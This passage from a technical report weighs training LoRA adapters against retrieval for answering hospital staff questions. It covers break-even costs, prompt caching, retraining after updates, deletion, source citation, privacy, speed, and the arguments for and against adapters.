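questions = cost of training / (tokens of text per question × price per token)

The hospital's small training plan costs about $14, with $10 for one LoRA run at Together AI and $4 for rewriting the documents with GPT OSS 120B. A plan on EntiGraph's scale costs about $300. For supplying the text, we assume a price of $0.20 per million input tokens, which is roughly what the earlier estimate for sorting facts with Qwen3-8B implies.

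Many providers also offer prompt caching, which saves the key-value cache for the start of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that start with exactly the same text. We assume that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Caching saves money on a handbook that starts every prompt, but it saves little on retrieved passages, because they change with each question.

| Text with each question | Cost per 1,000 questions | Questions to recover $14 | Questions to recover $300 |
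|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 retrieved tokens | $0.30 | 47,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 20,000 tokens, no caching | $4.00 | 3,500 | 75,000 |
| 20,000 tokens, cached | $0.40 | 35,000 | 750,000 |
| 100,000 tokens, no caching | $20.00 | 700 | 15,000 |
| 100,000 tokens, cached | $2.00 | 7,000 | 150,000 |

If staff ask 1,000 questions a day, the small plan becomes cheaper than retrieval after about seven weeks, and the large one after nearly three years. Compared with a long prompt without caching, the small plan can pay for itself within a day.

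The table leaves out labour and hosting, which can easily outweigh the costs it lists. Every $100 of staff time spent checking the training text adds about 330,000 questions to the break-even point against retrieval. If the adapter needs a dedicated H100 at $4,673 a month, while the untrained model can be paid for by the token, the hospital would have to ask over 15 million questions a month just to recover the hosting cost. Retrieval has setup costs too, but the hospital needs a search system anyway if it wants to choose among several adapters.

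A hospital that runs its own hardware pays for hosting either way, so it can compare the two methods by processor time. An H100 reads 1,500 tokens in about 0.06 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. The 28-minute LoRA run therefore takes as long as reading about 28,000 questions with 1,500 tokens each, or about 2,100 questions with 20,000 tokens each.

None of these calculations account for differences in answer quality. In most of the comparisons above, the trained model answered fewer questions correctly, and one wrong dose would cost more than the savings.

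### Updates, sources, privacy and speed

The break-even count starts again with every retraining. If the contact list changes weekly, the small plan needs 47,000 questions a week to break even with retrieval. The hospital would also have to repeat its tests for new and old facts after each retraining. With retrieval, someone changes 4417 to 4420 in one document, and the next answer can use the new number.

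Deleting a fact is also easier from a document store than from an adapter trained on everything. Removing a document takes effect at once, although copies may remain in logs and backups. The adapter has no separate part that holds one ward's extension, so the hospital would need to train it again without that fact. Training one adapter per document makes deletion easy, but brings back the problem of choosing among them. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *Latent Merger* that storing an adapter for every document may become unsustainable as new documents arrive. They merge the hypernetwork's intermediate output before it becomes an adapter, which worked better than merging finished adapters.

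Hypernetworks could make frequent updates practical. As *vSFT* (2026) points out, users can keep and edit the source as text and turn it into an adapter only when they need it. The corrected contact list would then become a new adapter in under a second, though with the accuracy losses described above.

Retrieval can show a nurse the passage behind an answer, so the nurse can check the dose and the protocol's date even if the model has misread the passage. A model trained on the facts can name a source, but it generates the name the same way it generates the answer and may invent it. Devine and colleagues label each chunk of a document with an identifier, hoping that later versions can cite it, but they haven't tested this.

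With a hosted model, both methods share data with the provider. Retrieval sends passages with every question, while training sends the whole collection at least once and leaves the provider with weights that contain it. Running the model locally avoids this. Retrieval makes it easier to control access within the hospital, because the search can skip documents that a user isn't allowed to see. Anyone who uses an adapter may be able to extract anything in its training text, so patient records shouldn't go into one that the whole staff shares.

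Adapters do have an advantage in speed and memory. Back and colleagues timed 30 questions about one story and found that rereading the full text each time was by far the slowest method. However, they didn't count the time spent training the adapters, and they didn't use prompt caching for the full-text method. Loading adapters from disk for every question was also slow, so a system with many adapters has to keep them in GPU memory. In Charakorn and colleagues' test, a text of 128,000 tokens needed more than 12 GB of extra memory in the prompt but less than 50 MB as an adapter, which could make an adapter the better choice on a small device.

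### The case for adapters

Some knowledge changes slowly and matters to nearly every question. A hospital's abbreviations, the layout of its departments and how its protocols fit together may affect an answer even when the question mentions none of them. A search program retrieves passages that resemble the question, so it can miss this background. Training the model on the background makes it available for every question without lengthening the prompt.

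An adapter can also improve how well a model uses text supplied with the question. In Back and colleagues' experiments, three merged adapters plus the full text beat the full text alone in seven of eight comparisons across four models. The Microsoft study found that training made retrieval worse on recent events, but that study used older models and simpler training text. Some of the gain in Back and colleagues' experiments may come from practice with the question format. Testing an adapter trained on questions about other documents would show how much.

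Models can also retain trained facts more firmly than facts supplied in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that models often dropped a fact in the prompt when a user challenged it, but usually kept one they had learned from varied documents. Yu and colleagues' retrieval model followed fewer than half of the medical passages that contradicted its earlier training. Those passages were false, but a model may be just as likely to disregard a correct passage about a protocol that has changed.

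An organisation with millions of questions a month about stable material, and its own hardware, could save a substantial amount of computing this way.

### The case against adapters

An adapter gives the model a compressed and sometimes faulty memory of a document that the hospital already has in full. The same Llama model, tested on the same articles, scored 42.4% with an adapter and 63.8% with retrieval. Training can also damage the model's old knowledge, whereas supplying text with the question leaves the weights unchanged. Using an adapter instead of retrieval saves the hospital about three hundredths of a cent per question.

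Using many adapters doesn't avoid this, because a program has to find the document that the question is about before it can switch on the right adapter. Once it has found the document, it can put the text in the prompt and get a more accurate answer with a source attached. Using the adapter instead saves only the time needed to process that text, and prompt caching already removes much of that time for documents that staff use often.

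Errors are also harder to correct in an adapter than in a retrieval system, where a person can read the passage and fix it. A wrong dose in an adapter could come from the original document, a faulty rewrite, too few repetitions or interference from another fact, and the hospital can only retrain the adapter and test it again.

This argument is weakest where the search fails or the model misuses what the search finds. The hospital can measure how often each happens before paying for any training, by running its test questions through the model with retrieval. If the right passage was missing from the prompt, the hospital should first improve the search. If the passage was there and the model still answered wrongly, training may help, but perhaps the model should be trained to use supplied passages rather than to learn the facts themselves.
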